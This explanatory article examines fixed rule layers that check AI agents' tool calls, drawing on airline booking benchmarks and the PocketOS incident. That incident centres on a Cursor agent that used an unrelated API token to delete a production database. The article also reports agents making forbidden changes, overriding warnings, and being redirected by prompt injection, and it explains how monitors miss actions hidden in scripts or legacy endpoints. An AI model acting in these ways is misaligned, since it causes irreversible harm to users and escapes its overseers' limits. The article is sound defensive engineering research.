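# Fixed rule layers around AI agents: when they make agents safer and when they fail

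## What a rule layer around an AI agent is

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, which are functions that look something up or change something, for example by reading an email, cancelling a booking or sending money. A rule layer is software outside the model that checks each call against fixed rules and allows or blocks it before the tool runs. Developers add rule layers because a model may follow its instructions one time and break them the next, and many tools carry out any well-formed request they receive. *ConfGuard* (2026), a paper on agents for industrial maintenance, calls a deterministic policy outside the model the dominant pattern of defence. A deterministic policy always gives the same verdict for the same inputs.

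### The agent's loop

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe the loop that nearly all agents share. A control program called the harness gives the model the user's task and the history of earlier tool calls and their results. The model then outputs either a tool call, which is a structured request naming a function and its arguments, or a statement that the task is complete. If the model outputs a tool call, the harness runs the function, adds the result to the history and starts the next round.

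Two runs of the same task in this loop can diverge early and end very differently, because the model samples the text of each call piece by piece from a probability distribution and every later step builds on what came before. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect with simulated customers of a shop and an airline. The best model tested, gpt-4o, completed about 61% of the shop's tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of completing the same task on all eight attempts was only about 25%. Results still vary when the randomness is turned down. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) ran the small model gpt-4o-mini on the airline tasks at temperature 0, where a model picks the most likely next fragment. It succeeded in 29.6% of runs, but completed only 8% of the tasks correctly in all five trials.

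Newer models also vary from one trial to the next. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) gave GPT-5 the same airline task four times. A customer with a ticket in basic economy, the cheapest class, asks for a refund and then for a different date. In one trial, the agent upgraded the cabin and then moved the flight. In another, it mentioned the upgrade but declined.

Some unwanted calls result from prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or a calendar invitation, and the model follows them as if the user had written them. A request to summarise an inbox can then end in a bank transfer to a stranger. A rule layer does not have to recognise the planted text, because it checks the proposed call whatever led to it. But it does need a rule that distinguishes bad transfers from good ones, which is harder. Tiffany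 and colleagues point out that sending money is right when the user has asked for a refund to go out, but theft when the user has asked for a summary.

### One call, from proposal to verdict

The airline in *τ-bench* has a written policy, which the agent receives in its prompt. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reproduces the relevant passage. "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", it reads, and it warns the agent that the API, the programming interface to the tools, does not check this. The tool is permissive: it executes any well-formed call, even one the policy forbids. (Not every limit depends on the agent. A payment method missing from the customer's profile produces an error, as Yao and colleagues note.)

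In one case from Cao, a simulated customer holds reservation OWZ4XL, three basic-economy seats from Newark to Los Angeles via Miami, and wants a nonstop flight on the same day. If the model proposes a call to the tool `update_reservation_flights` with that reservation number and the nonstop flight, HAT041, a harness without a rule layer passes the call on and the database changes.

With a rule layer, the agent's call to a tool goes first to a monitor. In the design that *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, the monitor records the action's type, its arguments and the messages around it. It adds facts about who is asking and what the system has done so far, then queries a policy engine, a program that works out whether this information implies that the action is prohibited. If the action is allowed, the monitor passes the call to the tool. If it is prohibited, the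 monitor blocks the call, and the agent receives a refusal message instead of a result. The agent can then explain the refusal to the customer or look for another way to complete the task.

The layer can also pause and ask a person to confirm an action. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a system built on separating what a model proposes from what the host application authorises, and lists confirmation among the safeguards for commands that delete, send or publish something. Tiffany and colleagues prefer to return refusals to the agent, because a user who must rule on every blocked call ends up doing the enforcement. They leave room for a separate confirmation step when an action is within the task but hard to undo, such as a large wire transfer.

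Developers also use safeguards that resemble rule layers but work differently. A model may not follow an instruction in its prompt; in one of Cao's trials, Mistral-Large-3 classified a reservation as ineligible for cancellation and cancelled it anyway. A text filter screens the model's writing, usually after it has responded, whereas a rule acts before a record changes. A judging model is a second language model that evaluates the first one's behaviour, and its verdicts can vary from run to run, as the agent's choices do.

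### A small rule in full

Reddy and colleagues define a rule, which they call a gate, as a function:

$$g(\text{tool name},\ \text{arguments},\ \text{database state}) \rightarrow \{\text{allow},\ \text{reject}\}$$

The function calls no model and writes nothing. For the basic-economy clause it could look like this:

```
def basic_economy_flights(call, database):
    if call.tool != "update_reservation_flights":
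        return ALLOW
    booking = database.reservations[call.reservation_id]
    if booking.cabin == "basic_economy" and call.flights != booking.flights:
        return BLOCK, "Basic economy flights cannot be changed."
    return ALLOW
```

The rule takes the tool's name, the reservation number and the requested flights from the call, and the cabin class and current flights from the database. It doesn't use the conversation, so a customer who insists that they have a more expensive ticket can't affect the result. A policy clause is state-decidable if software can detect a breach from the call's arguments and recorded data alone, and many clauses don't meet this condition. A database lookup can't determine whether an email faithfully summarises a document, to use an example from Tiffany and colleagues. Rules can also use other kinds of data. *ConfGuard* tests whether a value in the call is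 physically consistent with a calibrated model of the machine under maintenance.

The rule compares the old and new flights because the same tool also changes cabins, which the policy allows for "all reservations, including basic economy". To upgrade a cabin, an agent resubmits the old flights with the new class. A shorter rule that blocked every update to a basic-economy reservation would refuse this permitted call, an error known as a false block.

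The rule also depends on an answer from the database. If the database is down, or the reservation number matches nothing, the function crashes without allowing or refusing the call. The developer has to decide beforehand whether the system will then let the call through (fail open) or refuse it (fail closed). Reddy and colleagues chose to fail open and record the error, so that bugs in their rules would not add false blocks. Jin and colleagues name fail-closed execution as one answer to irreversible side effects. Failing open leaves the agent unguarded for as long as the fault lasts, while failing closed blocks legitimate work along with everything else.

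### Deterministic does not mean correct

Suppose the agent splits the Los Angeles request in two. The rule allows the first call, which upgrades the cabin to economy and keeps the old flights. The record now reads "economy", so the rule also allows the second call, which switches to the nonstop. The rule would have blocked a single call that asked for both changes.

Sources disagree on whether the two-step route breaks the policy. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* presents it as a legitimate solution that its model found, although the benchmark expected a refusal. Cao finds both readings defensible because the policy doesn't specify whether basic-economy status survives an upgrade. The benchmark's maintainers have since permitted the route in one task and refused it in another. Anthropic's system card, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5* from the newsletter thezvi, reports that the behaviour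 disappeared once the policy stated that no path to modification was acceptable.

If an airline wants the strict reading, the rule therefore makes the same error for every customer who upgrades first. To fix it, someone must decide what the policy means and then change the rule to check the class the customer first booked. If the database keeps only the current class, the airline must also start recording the original one.

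Better engineering of the checker does not remove the problem. *Agenra* (2026), a language for authorising agents' calls, runs its checks in a core whose functions have machine-checked proofs. According to the paper, the monitor still cannot enforce a requirement that nobody wrote down, and if an attacker has tampered with the directory of addresses, it correctly follows its lookup rule to the wrong address. Because the checks are deterministic, a developer who finds such an error can reproduce it, correct it and test the correction, which is much harder with a model that errs one time in four.

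### The reference monitor and what it can enforce

The design is half a century old. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) examined how people with different security clearances could share one computer when any of them might be hostile. His panel proposed a reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that user may do. The monitor must be protected from tampering, check every attempt, and be small enough to analyze and test completely. Anderson found that a commercial machine of the day did not meet these conditions. Its hardware confined each program to its own memory, but suspended this check whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf. The operating system, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was also far too large to verify.

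For agents, the first condition means that the model must have no way to edit its own limits. In *Agenra*, the agent may request actions but may not change the policy or issue approvals. The second condition, known since 1975 as complete mediation, is that every route to an action passes through the check. This is harder to achieve with agents because one tool call can contain many actions. When an agent asks to run a script, a monitor at the level of tool calls receives one request, but the script may open a hundred files and contact a server. According to *Kairos* (2026), such monitors "see only the actions an agent declares". *Kairos* instead isolates the agent and monitors the only channel in and out. *AgentBouncer* (2026) checks system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system, so it can stop one harmful operation inside a script and let the others proceed.

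Even a monitor that meets all of Anderson's conditions has a limit. In 2000 Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked what a mechanism can enforce if it only watches a program's steps and halts the program before a violation. His answer was safety properties, which stipulate that nothing bad happens. Write $G$ for the set of acceptable runs, $\sigma$ for a run and $\sigma[..i]$ for its first $i$ steps. $G$ is a safety property when

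$$\sigma \notin G \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\ \forall \tau:\ \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin G$$

In words, every unacceptable run contains a moment after which no continuation $\tau$ can make it acceptable, and the monitor has to step in before that moment. "Never send a message after reading a file" is a safety property. "Nobody waits forever for a resource" is not, because however long someone has waited, the next step might still end the wait. It becomes a safety property if the waiting time has a maximum.

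The airline's rule layer can likewise block a forbidden refund, but it can't ensure that a customer who is owed a refund gets one. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own system. If planted text gets the agent to stop working, it makes no forbidden calls, so the monitor has nothing to block.

Schneider's result concerns monitors that can only halt a program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker proved in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) that a monitor that can also suppress a program's actions and insert others can enforce strictly more policies. *Kairos* applies this idea to agents by holding back an effect until the monitor has validated it. The agent must then be notified of any refusal, or it will continue as though the effect had taken place.

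### Counting the two errors

Schneider also concluded that making such a monitor stricter never causes it to miss a violation. A monitor that forbids everything therefore enforces every safety property, but it is useless. So a rule layer should be judged on both the violations it lets through and the permitted calls it refuses. Ligatti and colleagues call a mechanism sound if it lets no violations through and transparent if it leaves acceptable behaviour intact.

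Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 calls, of which 2% are violations. The rules catch 90% of the violations but wrongly block 1% of the permitted calls.

| | Blocked | Executed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Permitted calls | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| All calls | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Twenty violations still go through, and the rules wrongly block 98 permitted calls. The precision of the rules, the share of their blocks that stopped a real violation, is 180/278, or about 65%. The rules block only one permitted call in a hundred, but permitted calls outnumber violations by 49 to 1, so more than a third of all blocks are mistakes.

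Precision therefore depends on the agent as well as on the rule. If a better model attempts violations in only 0.2% of calls, the same rules stop 18 violations and still block about 100 permitted calls, so precision falls to roughly 15%. Precision can also differ between rules within one layer. In the airline set that Reddy and colleagues audited, one rule had a precision of 100% and another 5%. Whether a layer is worth having also depends on how much harm the violations and false blocks cause. The rules may do more harm than good if the 20 missed violations are misplaced seat changes and the 98 false blocks leave passengers stranded. If every violation is an irreversible payment to a thief, the rules are probably worth having even if they annoy 98 customers.

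## Four hand-written rules for an airline booking agent

A rule layer can make an agent more useful as well as safer, even though it sometimes blocks permitted calls. Reddy and colleagues put four short Python rules in front of an airline booking agent's tools, and the share of runs that gpt-4o-mini completed correctly rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. The size of this gain depends on how the test scores a run, which rules the layer contains, and above all how often the agent attempts calls that break the policy.

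### The test

The airline tasks come from *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to *τ-bench*. The agent has six tools for reading and six for writing to a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. In each of the 50 tasks, a second language model plays a customer from a script. One customer, for example, wants to repeat a recent flight from Chicago to Philadelphia and bring a friend, but will go without the friend if the price exceeds $500.

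According to *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a program scores the agent by replaying the correct actions on a fresh copy of the database. The agent succeeds only if its own database matches that copy exactly and it has told the customer every required fact. Policy compliance is not scored separately, so a breach causes failure only if it leaves a wrong record or leads the agent to omit a required fact.

The scores contain some noise. Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists known faults, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 original *τ-bench* airline tasks, so Reddy and colleagues used a corrected set. Annotators who reviewed 100 airline conversations for Barres and colleagues found errors by the simulated customer in 47, including 13 where the error made the task impossible to complete. Such errors lower the score with and without rules, so the difference between the two scores is more informative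 than either score alone.

### Failures without an error message

In 78% of the failures that Reddy and colleagues observed with gpt-4o-mini, the final database was wrong but no tool had returned an error. The airline's tools are permissive. A tool such as `cancel_reservation` may check that the reservation exists and then set its status to "cancelled", without checking the fare, the booking date or the insurance. The agent therefore has to apply the right policy clause before it calls the tool. If it doesn't, the tool still returns its usual confirmation, the agent tells the customer that everything is in order, and an operator who reads the transcript finds nothing to investigate. Running the agent again doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows which runs to repeat.

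However, rules could not prevent all of the silent failures behind the 78% figure, because a permitted change to the wrong flight is just as silent as a forbidden cancellation. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) found that Qwen3.6-35B, a small open model, wrote something to the airline database that the correct solution did not contain in 57 of 200 runs. In 38 of those 57, the agent made an eligible call with wrong details, such as the wrong flight, payment method or passenger data, which a rule that checks eligibility would not block.

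### What the four rules check

| Rule | Calls it checks | What it reads | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | Cancellations | Fare, booking time, insurance, flights already flown | Cancellations of ineligible reservations |
| Baggage allowance | Baggage updates | Cabin, membership level, bags | Wrong charges for free bags; removal of bags |
| Passenger count | Passenger updates | Number of passengers on the reservation | Any change in that number |
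| Read before write | All writes | Records the agent has opened in this session | Writes to a record it has not opened |

Reddy and colleagues define a rule in terms of only the tool name, the arguments and the database, but the read-before-write rule also needs a log of what the agent has done. They also tested a fifth candidate, a basic-economy rule like the one worked through in the previous section, but left it out of the final set.

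The cancellation rule encodes the clause with the most conditions. As Zhang and colleagues summarise it, a customer may cancel within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline has cancelled a flight, the ticket is in business class, or the customer has insurance. Software can look up each of these in the reservation. But insurance covers only some reasons for cancelling, and the customer gives the reason in conversation, so a rule can check that the customer bought insurance but not that the claim is valid. In one task described in SASY's *Tau2 Airline Benchmark*, a customer wants to cancel because of a friend's birthday, which the insurance does not cover.

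Much of the airline's policy has this problem. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) estimate that about two thirds of its requirements concern procedure, such as offering insurance, summarising the change and getting the customer's explicit consent before changing the database. Few of these are state-decidable, because the database has no field for what the customer agreed to. Kang and colleagues also hid the conversation from a language model that approved or blocked each write. In the 104 runs that required a database change, the model approved no writes because it could not tell legitimate changes from violations.

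Developers can make more clauses checkable from the system's state by recording more information. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) stores each confirmation as a record that applies to one exact action and expires after a single use. In the paper's tests, a rule requiring this record stopped 338 writes that the customer had not confirmed. But something still has to turn "yes, go ahead" into a record. In the experiments, another language model did this and sometimes made mistakes.

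### Twelve points, twice

Reddy and colleagues ran gpt-4o-mini on each task five times without the rules and five times with them, for a total of 250 runs per condition. Another model, gpt-4.1, played the customer. The scoring replays the agent's recorded calls in a fresh environment without a rule layer. Blocked calls would have gone through in the replay, so the researchers deleted them from the record first.

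The number of successful runs rose from 74 without rules to 105 with them, a gain of 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2). The interval comes from 20,000 random samples, each made by drawing 50 tasks from the original 50, with repeats allowed, and comparing the two conditions on those tasks. When the experiment was repeated with 15 new random seeds per task, success rose from 30.8% without rules to 43.1% with them, a gain of 12.3 points.

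The repeat makes it unlikely that the gain came from a lucky set of runs, but it is weaker evidence that the rules would help on other tasks. The second experiment had three times as many runs, yet its confidence interval is as wide as the first one's, about 17 points, which suggests that most of the uncertainty comes from differences between tasks. The gain also depends heavily on which tasks are chosen. It was 30 points on eight tasks that the researchers had picked for their many violations. The researchers wrote the rules from the policy and tested them on the same 50 tasks throughout. They acknowledge that a stricter test would freeze the rules and then run them on tasks the rule writers had never seen.

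The rules had a larger effect on consistency. The benchmark measures this with pass^k, the chance that an agent completes a task in all of $k$ attempts. If task $t$ succeeded in $c_t$ of $n$ runs, and $T$ is the set of tasks, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \binom{c_t}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With five runs per task, pass^5 is simply the share of tasks that succeeded every time.

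| Attempts that must all succeed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without rules | 29.6% | 16.8% | 11.6% | 9.2% | 8.0% |
| With four rules | 42.0% | 33.2% | 29.4% | 27.2% | 26.0% |

With the rules, the agent went from four fully dependable tasks to 13. If every task had the same 42% chance of success, the agent would succeed five times in a row on only about 1% of tasks. Instead, its successes cluster in particular tasks, which it now completes nearly every time, as one would expect from rules that give the same verdict on every run.

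A newer model, gpt-5.2, improved by a similar amount, from 61.2% to 71.6%. This result is weaker evidence because the researchers ran five trials per task and did not repeat the experiment. The confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, so the true gain could be close to zero.

### Why the gain sits where rules fire

A rule can change the outcome of a run only if it fires (blocks a call). Reddy and colleagues therefore divided the tasks by whether any rule fired in the runs with rules.

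| Tasks | Without rules | With rules | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 where a rule fired | 18 of 130 runs (13.8%) | 43 of 130 (33.1%) | +19.2 points |
| 24 where none fired | 56 of 120 runs (46.7%) | 62 of 120 (51.7%) | +5.0 points |

Of the 31 additional successes, 25 come from the tasks where a rule fired. The 5-point rise in the other tasks could be due to chance (its interval runs from −5.0 to +14.2) and gives an idea of how much scores vary when no rule fires. The difference is larger for gpt-5.2, whose successes doubled from 30 to 60 of 90 runs in the 18 tasks where a rule fired but fell from 123 to 119 of 160 runs in the rest. *NOMOS* (2026), which compiles its rules automatically from the written policy, also reports that its airline gain was concentrated in tasks where rules fired.

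This is partly because 24 of the 50 tasks, according to Zhang and colleagues, are solved by changing nothing in the database. In these tasks, the customer wants something forbidden and the agent should refuse. If a rule blocks the forbidden call, the database stays in the state required to pass, and the agent only has to avoid making any other changes. Without the rule, one wrongful cancellation fails the run, and the agent can't recover.

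In Task 48, the clearest example, the customer claims to have booked that morning, which would allow a free cancellation, but according to SASY the record shows the booking was made 13 days earlier. The cancellation rule takes the booking time from the database, not from the customer. Reddy and colleagues report that agents with this rule handled the task correctly in 16 of 16 runs, while agents without rules did so in at most one of 16.

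A benchmark in which nearly half of all tasks end in a refusal probably overstates the benefit of rule layers. Most real customers do not try to get forbidden refunds, so rules would have fewer failures to prevent in real use.

### How often each rule was right

Reddy and colleagues measured each rule's precision by comparing every call it blocked with the benchmark's correct solution. A block counts as right if the solution avoids the call and as false if the solution makes it. The last column gives the change in the success rate when they removed that rule from the full set of five candidates.

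| Rule | Blocks that were right | Precision | Success after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 of 161 | 100% | −2 |
| Passenger count | 9 of 9 | 100% | +4 |
| Basic economy | 15 of 18 | 83% | +6 |
| Read before write | 70 of 90 | 78% | +3 |
| Baggage allowance | 2 of 42 | 5% | +3 |

The baggage rule was wrong in 40 of its 42 blocks. The layer's overall accuracy hid this, because 257 of all 320 blocks (80%) were right. The final set of four rules still included the baggage rule but not the more accurate basic-economy rule.

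The paper attributes nearly the whole gain to the cancellation rule. The precision figures make this plausible, since that rule accounts for half of all blocks and never misfired. The removal figures support it less well, because removing a rule responsible for a 12-point gain should lower the score by about 12 points, and it fell by only two. Removing any one of the other rules appeared to raise the score, even the passenger rule, which was right every time. Yet a larger set of six rules scored 46.0%, higher than the chosen four. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these changes, and they are about as large as the 5-point drift in tasks where no rule fired, so they probably contain a lot of noise.

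The audit also counts a block as false if the correct solution contains the blocked call, even when the agent made the call too early and the policy required the block. For example, an agent might try to make a legitimate change before opening the customer's record. The read-before-write rule is right to stop it, but the audit counts a false block. Some of the rule's 20 false blocks may be of this kind. Zhang and colleagues encountered a similar case with their own rules in task 32, where the correct solution upgrades a basic-economy ticket and then changes the flight. The agent tried to change the flight first, and the rule blocked the call, as the policy requires, although the solution includes the same call.

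Precision also doesn't measure the violations that a rule misses. Zhang and colleagues estimated these for 16 rules that a model compiled from the same policy. They replayed 200 recorded runs by gpt-4.1-mini. In 41 runs, the agent's only mistake was an extra write, and the rules would have caught 28 of those. A rule fired in 48 runs, 44 of which contained a wrongful write.

### Tools that need no extra rules

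The shop in τ²-bench has its own policy, but its tools enforce much of it. A customer may cancel an order only while it is pending and only for one of two accepted reasons. If the agent tries to cancel a delivered order, the tool returns an error and changes nothing. A rule that checks the same conditions is redundant at best. When Reddy and colleagues added rules to eight of the shop's tasks, successes fell from 40 to 37 of 64 runs. The difference is small enough to be chance, but they traced most of it to a bug in one rule, which kept blocking the agent's corrected attempts even though the tool would have accepted them.

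They also tested BFCL, a benchmark of how well models call functions. A rule that checked whether the called function existed never fired in 200 entries, and scores barely changed (52.5% without it, 51.0% with it). Agents there mostly fail by calling functions in the wrong order, and bad calls generally return an error.

A rule about what the policy allows also can't block a permitted change that the customer didn't ask for. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B, a larger open model, made such changes in 54% of its runs for the telephone company in τ²-bench, most often by switching on roaming.

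Reddy and colleagues use cases like these to derive five conditions a benchmark must meet to show a gain from rules. The agent must act through structured calls, the tools must be permissive, the policy must be state-decidable, the score must depend on the final state, and the tasks must tempt the agent into violations. They looked for a second benchmark that meets all five and found none. The nearest, a simulated office called WorkBench, has permissive tools, but its tasks rarely lead agents to break a rule. The positive result therefore rests on one airline benchmark. Many real business systems meet the first four conditions, though, and companies can check for them before writing any rules. A company that controls its own tools can also put the check inside the tool, as the shop does.

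### After a block

After the rule layer blocks a write, the agent still has to finish the task. In a run that Zhang and colleagues describe, the agent agreed to an ineligible cancellation and called the cancellation tool. The rule layer returned a refusal that listed the four conditions for cancellation. The agent then explained to the customer why none of them applied, and the run succeeded.

The rules don't always work this well. In task 39, gpt-4o-mini kept triggering the refusal instead of finding a permitted plan, and failed all five runs. gpt-5.2 did worse with the rules than without them on three tasks in which rules fired. Reddy and colleagues take this as a sign that rules chosen for one model may block too much for another.

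Their refusals include a reason, so the gain could come from the block or from the explanation, and their experiment can't separate the two. Sankar and colleagues tested the effect of explanations on five Qwen models across the airline, the shop and the telephone company. One version of their rule layer told the agent only that the call had not gone through, and another named the broken rule and added a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm. Explanations cut down on pointless retries, with agents running into 719 blocks instead of 983, and raised the number of blocked actions that agents later carried out properly from 34 to 48. Overall success was 70.9% with explanations and 68.9% without, a difference that could be chance and is far smaller than the earlier 12-point gain.

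Reddy and colleagues also did not test whether a better prompt would work as well as the rules. They argue that a better prompt could not have helped in cases like task 48, because the agent has the rule but relies on a false booking date. That claim seems too strong, since the true date is in the database and the agent has a tool to read it.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes close to providing the missing comparison. They gave Qwen3-235B the airline tasks in four versions, with 100 runs each and the full policy always in the prompt. The first version had no rule layer. In the second, software added a note to each record the agent opened, with details such as the booking's age and which changes the rules forbade, but blocked nothing. In the third, the layer blocked a forbidden call once and explained why, but let it through if the agent repeated it. The fourth blocked forbidden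 calls every time.

| Version | Successful runs | Forbidden writes carried out |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 39% | 26 |
| Notes on each record | 52% | 4 |
| Warning that the agent can override | 49% | 8 |
| Block | 54% | 0 |

The differences in success between the last three are too small to separate from chance. Most of the improvement in task success may therefore come from giving the agent the right facts at the right moment, and a developer who cares only about completed tasks might not need to block anything. However, only the hard block reduced the number of forbidden writes to zero. In nine cases, agents repeated a call after a warning, and eight of those calls still broke the policy. In one run, the simulated customer insisted that a colleague had promised a refund, and the agent cancelled the booking "as a goodwill gesture".

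### Newer models

OpenAI released gpt-4o-mini in 2024 and gpt-5.2 in 2025, and has since released stronger models. The most similar tests on other models used different rules, which language models drafted from the same airline policy, and had mixed results.

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, blocking rules produced the 15-point gain for Qwen3-235B shown above but had no measurable effect on the newer Qwen3.6-35B, which went from 73.0% to 75.5%. The two models differ in how often they attempt something forbidden. Without a rule layer, Qwen3-235B did so in 24% of its runs and Qwen3.6-35B in 3.5%. Size does not explain the difference, since the even smaller Qwen3.5-9B did so in 3% of its runs. Sankar and colleagues found something similar with their five Qwen models. Unguarded agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls, in only 28 of 1,390 runs, and the rule layer with explanations barely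 changed task success (72.7% before, 70.9% after).

Rules made some stronger models perform worse. Kang and colleagues tested ToolGuard, a system of generated Python rules, on three commercial models. They counted a task as complete only if the agent succeeded in all four attempts. They also separated the 24 tasks that call for a refusal from the 26 that call for a change to the database.

| Agent | Refusal tasks completed | Change tasks completed | All 50 tasks |
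|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 18 → 21 | 5 → 5 | 46% → 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23 → 24 | 13 → 5 | 72% → 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18 → 19 | 6 → 3 | 48% → 44% |

Sonnet 4.6 already refused correctly in 23 of the 24 tasks on its own, so the rules could correct at most one more. They corrected that one, but their false blocks also made the agent fail eight tasks in which the customer was entitled to a change. Other rules can avoid this, since those that Zhang and colleagues used would have allowed all 49 writes in the benchmark's correct solutions. But when an agent rarely breaks the policy, a rule layer can add little to task success, and even a few false blocks can outweigh that gain.

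## A coding agent that deleted a company's database

The airline agent could act only through a dozen tools, each with a fixed set of named arguments. Coding agents usually also have a command line, which lets them run almost any program on a developer's computer. On 24 April 2026 such an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides car-rental firms with software for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Some kind of limit existed at four points, from the agent's prompt to the cloud provider's servers, but none stopped the deletion.

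### One request, nine seconds

According to PocketOS founder Jer Crane in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was the one built into the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers try out changes before customers use them. When a credential did not match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. To do this it needed an API token, which works like a password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes.

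The agent then used curl, a program that sends web requests, to send Railway a `volumeDelete` instruction with the volume's ID. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume. The whole process took nine seconds. The volume held the production database that PocketOS's customers depend on, and the database's backups seemed to have been deleted too.

The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. PocketOS restored it, but on Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

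Crane announced on Sunday that the data had been recovered, Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the recovery took 30 minutes from the time he and Crane got in touch, although Crane had by then waited more than 30 hours for a definite answer from the company. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. Crane had good reason to think they were gone, because Railway had warned in its documentation that "Wiping a volume deletes all backups". Railway repeats the warning in its current guide and recommends exporting the data separately.

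When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote what headlines called a confession. In it, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the principles it had broken. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that AI systems generate such statements from patterns in their training data and the conversation, without truly understanding consequences, so the text is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The deletion command is firmer evidence because Crane and Railway published the same one.

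### Where a limit could have stopped it

The prompt did contain a limit. The agent's text quotes an instruction never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them, and Crane writes that this is consistent with Cursor's documented prompt and PocketOS's own rules. But git is a program that tracks versions of code, so the instruction, read strictly, doesn't cover a request to delete storage. A broader instruction might have helped, but Crane concludes that system prompts "are advisory, not enforcing".

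Cursor could have stopped the command before it ran, depending on its settings. A reply in *'Composer 2 Fast' prompting to approve most, if not all*, a thread on Cursor's forum about a version from March 2026, lists three settings, including Run Everything and Ask Every Time. Run Everything executes each command without asking, so nothing in Cursor would have prevented the deletion. Ask Every Time would have shown someone the command first. That person would have seen the word `volumeDelete` and a string of characters identifying the volume, but nothing indicating that the volume was in production.

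The recommended setting, Run in Sandbox, confines commands to an isolated environment. According to Cursor's current documentation, *Run Modes*, sandboxed commands can by default reach only a list of common developer sites. Railway's API is not on the list, so under these defaults the request would have failed unless the agent got permission to run it outside the sandbox. The defaults may have been different in April. Crane does not mention which setting PocketOS used, so it is unclear whether Cursor's limits failed or someone had turned them off.

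Crane and Railway disagree most about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it permits everything. Abdelwahab answers that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the widest scope available, but concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious. Railway's *Public API* lists an account token that can access all of a user's resources, a workspace token, and a project token that can access only one environment in one project.

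A project token for staging would have stopped the deletion. But Crane needed a token to manage domains, and if those domains belonged to the live service, the token needed access to production. The three token types limit where a token works but not what it can do there, so a production token would probably also have allowed the deletion. Crane therefore seems to be right that tokens can't be restricted by operation, though wrong that they can't be restricted by environment. A token that could change domains but not delete storage would have stopped the call wherever the volume was. Railway now advises developers to choose the narrowest token that does the job.

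The agent also had to read the token before using it. Since October 2026, Cursor has let users require approval before the agent reads files outside the project's folder, but by default the agent can read them without approval. This setting would have helped only if the token was stored outside that folder.

Railway's servers were the last place where a limit could have stopped the deletion. A customer who deleted a volume in Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. Cooper told ABC News that the agent had called a "legacy endpoint", an older address for API requests, which lacked the delay. This was a failure of complete mediation because the safeguard covered deletions through the dashboard but not through the API. Railway has since added the delay to the API.

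A delay would have let Crane reverse the deletion, though it would not have blocked the call. It also causes no false blocks, because the server postpones every deletion and doesn't have to distinguish bad ones from good ones. The drawback is that unwanted data is stored for two more days. Crane asks for a stricter check, a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, for example by text message. That would have stopped this call if the recipient had read the message carefully. It would also hold up the automated deployment scripts that Abdelwahab says have always relied on the API to act immediately.

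### Why commands are harder to check than tool calls

Suppose the agent could delete storage only through a tool called `delete_volume` that takes the volume's number as a named argument. A rule as short as the airline's basic-economy rule could look up the volume, find that it belongs to production and block the call.

But the agent used the command line, where the only argument was a line of text. The line began with curl, which can send both harmless and destructive requests. The word `volumeDelete` came later, in text that curl forwards without interpreting and only Railway's server acts on. Even a rule that matched the word could not have determined from the command whether the volume was in production, because that information was in Railway's records.

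A rule layer can search commands for dangerous words, but many different commands can have the same effect, so a list of forbidden commands is always incomplete. Cursor, for example, has a protection that stops its agent from deleting files automatically. This is useful on a developer's own machine, but the PocketOS agent deleted no local file. Snowflake, a data company, takes a more cautious approach to commands with unclear effects. According to its documentation, *Permission modes*, its agent may ask again before running a stored procedure (a program kept inside the database), even if the user chose "Always allow", because it can't always determine what the procedure does.

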